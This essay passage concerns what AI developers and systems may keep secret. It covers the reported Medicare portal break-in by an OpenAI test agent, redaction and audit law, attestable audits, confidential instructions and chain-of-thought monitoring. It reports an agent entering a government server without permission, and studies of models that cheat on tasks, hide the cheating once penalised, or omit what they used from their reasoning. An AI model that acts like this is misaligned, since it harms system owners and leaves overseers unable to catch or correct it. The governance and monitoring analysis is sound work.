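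Splitting the key deals with much of this. The company and a judge or other outside official could each hold a part, so that neither could identify a user alone. Cryptography can enforce the split, so users wouldn't have to rely on a promise. If an attack seemed to be hours away and the official didn't answer, the company could use an emergency override, as long as the official automatically received a record and reviewed the decision the next day. Someone independent should also read the logs for cases the company chose not to pursue. This is plausible, since in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and they can publish what they find with customer data removed.

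A split key gives no protection if both holders agree to look for something else. A government could order a company to search for people organising a protest, and the same filter, summaries and reviewers would find them as efficiently as they find killers. Trask and colleagues count the power to modify a flow as part of governance. The outside official should therefore have to approve any change to what the filter searches for, and the company should publish the change before it takes effect.

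## What may AI developers and AI systems keep secret?

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the government 83 days later. It was also keeping secrets that few people would want it to disclose, such as its users' conversations. A rule that works well for one of these kinds of secret may be terrible for another.

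| What the developer withholds | Whom silence protects | Whom silence endangers |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and people whom a thief could use the model to attack | People who rely on claims about the model that nobody outside can check |
| Dangerous technical detail | Potential victims | Defenders who need the detail to fix a weakness |
| Trade secrets | The developer and its investors | The public, if the secret conceals a danger |
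| Users' data | Users | Anyone a user is planning to hurt |
| Safety test results | The developer's reputation, and sometimes the test itself | Users and bystanders |
| Incidents | The developer, and briefly a victim with an unrepaired system | The victim, and others exposed to the same fault |

Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer who publishes its weights can no longer verify how people use the model or prevent misuse by technical means. The decision to publish also affects everybody, although one company makes it. These are strong reasons to keep the weights secret if a model is dangerous, but weak ones if it can do little harm.

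Dangerous technical details include instructions for making a weapon and descriptions of security holes. The owner of a server needs to know about a security hole in it. There is much less reason to keep the hole secret once the owner has fixed it, but instructions for a weapon may stay dangerous for decades.

Posner distinguishes a chair expert, who may keep quiet about a bargain, from a house owner, who must reveal a hidden defect. The distinction is useful for AI developers' trade secrets and test results. A cheaper way to train a model resembles the expert's knowledge, since nobody would pay to discover it if rivals could copy it at once. A test result showing that the model helps strangers make poisons is more like the defect. But the developer had to pay for the test, and if testing is optional, a duty to publish bad results gives it a reason not to test. A law can deal with this by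 requiring the tests as well as publication.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent got into the Medicare portal.

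By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It explained that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and had read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the break-in and the discovery a day earlier, presumably because of the time difference, and counts 84 days.)

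For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, so it had nothing to keep secret, though it may have been monitoring its agents badly. For the next 29 days, it did know. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

OpenAI had some reason to check first. A search through billions of runs will produce many false alarms, and a foreign government would soon stop reading warnings that proved unfounded. But Services Australia could check its own server faster than OpenAI could. Its staff began validating the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness the next day. A provisional warning in August would probably have let them confirm it sooner. While OpenAI waited, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

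OpenAI's silence towards Services Australia mainly protected OpenAI. To protect the victim, the company could have told the agency privately and kept the technical details from everyone else until the agency had repaired the server.

The company also chose a poor way to tell the agency. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. That inbox was reasonable for a stranger reporting a weakness, but OpenAI's own agent had exploited this one. The government was slow too. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

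### What the law lets developers black out

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became law in September, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a summary of those assessments when they release a model. Developers may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

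The duty to explain redactions is a form of second-order publicity, because readers learn why information was withheld without learning the information itself. But the developer decides which redactions are necessary, and may be tempted to call an embarrassing result a trade secret.

An outside reader can help check whether redactions are justified. METR (2025) read the redacted and unredacted versions of a risk report by Anthropic and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR also read five passages of a later report that the public couldn't see (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). It could do this because Anthropic had agreed.

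The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, allows redactions on the same grounds but goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can read all the unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises, take no copies and keep them confidential. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer still chooses the auditor, though, so an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient.

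WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected to making private auditors reach "highly subjective" conclusions. Auditors will have to make some subjective judgments, but their main task is to decide whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. The more serious worry is that a developer with an undemanding framework could pass the audit easily.

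DLA Piper (2026) notes that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. Officials therefore have to trust the auditor, who sees more than they do, about whatever the developer has redacted. If an unredacted copy does reach them, the law protects it from freedom-of-information requests.

The European Union relies more on the regulator. Under its AI Act (2024), developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office when it asks. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Officials have a duty to protect trade secrets, so a developer can share information with regulators without making it public. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds deadlines and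 outside evaluation.

| | California | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Not compulsory | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Outsider entitled to full safety documents | None named | The auditor | The AI Office |

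OpenAI's 29 days would have exceeded any of these deadlines, but the deadlines probably wouldn't have applied. California and Illinois both define a "critical safety incident" as death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. An agent that reads some files on a government server falls far below that. The EU's definition also focuses on serious harm, such as death or lasting disruption to critical infrastructure.

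Even if the American definitions had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to tell state officials, not Services Australia. The reports are also exempt from public-records laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals. Withholding details that could help an attacker makes sense, but a victim needs more than an annual total to repair a server. A better rule would require a developer with good reason to believe that its agent had entered a system without permission to warn the system's owner within a few days. Illinois's reporting deadline already runs from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief.

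Staff can sometimes fill these gaps. California forbids contracts that stop certain employees from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, so a developer can't buy their silence about such a danger as Priya's employer bought hers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to whoever made the report. Illinois protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who learns of a danger informally may not be covered.

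Both states let developers omit information but forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. For example, a developer may redact a test result but may not falsely report that the model passed. Bok made a similar distinction between secrecy and lying.

### Auditing a model without receiving it

Suppose a developer claims that its model almost never gives abusive answers. If the developer saw an auditor's questions, it could train the model to pass. An auditor who received the weights could copy them, which Bluemke and colleagues call the copy problem. They also describe an edit problem, in which the developer could change the model after the audit and users could not tell.

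In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that addresses both with a secure enclave, the kind of sealed-off computer area that Google uses to analyse recordings.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and on the program that will mark the answers.
2. The enclave starts up with published software, and its chip signs a statement of exactly what is running. Nobody can extract the key it signs with.
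3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. A public log records the result alongside digital fingerprints of the model and the test. When someone later uses the model inside an enclave, she can check that it has the same fingerprint.

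Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The model gave toxic answers to 2.4 per cent of the prompts in one test, close to the 2.6 per cent on an ordinary graphics processor. But they had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, and it got 51.4 per cent of the answers right on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version. A certificate for a compressed model is therefore imperfect evidence about the full one.

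The audit was also expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues think that newer processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times. Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware. Running the audit on several companies' hardware would make the result harder to fake, but the secrets would be less safe, because a flaw in any one enclave could leak them.

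A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. For small models that work on tables of data, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports proofs that hid both the model and its inputs, and took less than a second to produce and about a seventh to a third of a second to check. For larger models, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the time and memory required still depend heavily on the model's design and the length of the text.

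Both methods prove that a particular model got a particular score. They can't prove that the test was good, and an auditor who submits fixed questions can't pursue a suspicion. No score would have revealed that OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for a month before telling anyone. Finding that out required reading the company's records or emails, which an Illinois auditor working in a developer's office might be able to do. In July 2026, METR published a proposal on what access outside investigators would need after an incident like this and how they should share their findings.

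### Confidential instructions

AI systems also withhold information from their users. Suppose a phone company builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude or one of OpenAI's models. It instructs the model to recommend its premium tariff and to keep the instructions confidential. A customer then asks whether the company has told the chatbot what to recommend.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version) describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both let a chatbot refuse to repeat its instructions but forbid it to claim that it has none. Anthropic also lets a business give Claude another name and keep quiet about which model it uses, but Claude may not deny being Claude, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

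The customer then asks for the cheapest tariff. If the chatbot names the premium one, it is lying. If it truthfully answers that most customers love the premium tariff, it is still trying to make her believe something false. Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to do either, since it also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements. OpenAI similarly treats a deliberate omission as a kind of lie if the missing fact would materially change what the user understands. It makes an exception for confidential instructions, though the model still may not lie about them.

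That exception is reasonable for a company's unpublished plans, but a business could abuse it by putting whatever it wants to hide into the instructions. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. For example, a customer who is told "I can't compare tariffs here" can check another website. Anthropic also forbids businesses to turn Claude against its users' basic interests.

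### Can an assistant keep personal information in context?

An AI assistant that remembers its user has to decide what to tell other people about them. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tests how well AI models do this, using Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. The models carry out tasks for invented users, each with more than 100 personal facts. Each fact is necessary for some tasks and inappropriate to share in others. For example, a user's lithium prescription belongs in a message to a new doctor but not in one to a landlord.

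The worst model revealed up to 69 per cent of the facts it should have withheld. OpenAI's GPT-5 revealed only 0.1 per cent after one task, but 9.6 per cent after 40. Over five runs of the same prompts, the figure reached 25.1 per cent, because the model revealed different facts each time. Telling models to be careful about privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

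The test's users were invented, and newer models may be more discreet. But small risks add up when people use an assistant every day. If an assistant wrongly reveals a particular fact once in every 400 tasks, the chance that it will have revealed that fact after 40 tasks is nearly 10 per cent. A secretary who revealed a tenth of her employer's secrets in two months would probably be dismissed. The test also shows that silence isn't enough, because an assistant that never mentioned lithium would be dangerous when Ruth saw a new doctor.

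### Reading an AI system's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers sometimes hide this text from users, partly because competitors could learn from it. Hiding it from the people who oversee the model is much harder to justify, because it would let the model avoid a check on actions such as breaking into a server.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) tested how well one model could catch another cheating on programming problems. The monitor caught 95 per cent of one kind of cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it could see only the actions. The paper also found that if developers punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may keep cheating but stop mentioning it. Overseers therefore learn more if they read the reasoning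 without punishing the model for what it says there.

A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a model had used one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Reading the reasoning can therefore reveal a plan to cheat, but an overseer who finds no such plan can't conclude that the model is honest.

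Inspecting a model's reasoning can expose users' secrets. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green et al., 2025) found that models working as personal assistants often wrote sensitive information in their reasoning. Longer reasoning made their final answers more careful but put more private information into the reasoning. This is hard to avoid. If Ruth asks an assistant to arrange an afternoon off, it may write in its reasoning that she takes lithium and that her employer shouldn't know. An overseer who reads this learns both that the assistant is discreet and that Ruth takes lithium.

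Software could read the reasoning first and pass on only suspicious extracts, using staged access like that for users' chats. Internal tests raise fewer privacy concerns because they usually involve no customer. When OpenAI's agent attacked the Medicare portal, it was working on a question the company had set, so users' privacy was no reason to leave its reasoning unread.

AI systems might have an interest in privacy too. In *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that some safety measures, including surveillance, would raise ethical questions if used on humans or other animals. They conclude that, if AI systems can have interests, there is a moderately strong tension between protecting people from these systems and treating the systems well.

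Benn's argument about hidden watchers suggests why secretly watching an AI system might wrong it. The argument applies only to beings with beliefs about whether they are alone, and nobody knows whether today's AI systems have such beliefs, like the couple in the bushes in his example, or lack them, like the bird an ornithologist watches. Nagel argues for protecting private thoughts because people would have to severely limit what they think if others could see it. His reason might also apply to an AI system if it could mind having to do so.

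Even if AI systems have an interest in privacy, they don't yet have a good claim to hide their reasoning from overseers. People can tolerate each other's private thoughts partly because one person can usually do only so much damage, and because they have long experience of how other people behave. Neither reason applies to a system that can attack a government server without its developer noticing for weeks. But a possible interest in privacy is a reason to tell AI systems that overseers may read their reasoning, and to let people read it only for a purpose such as safety.
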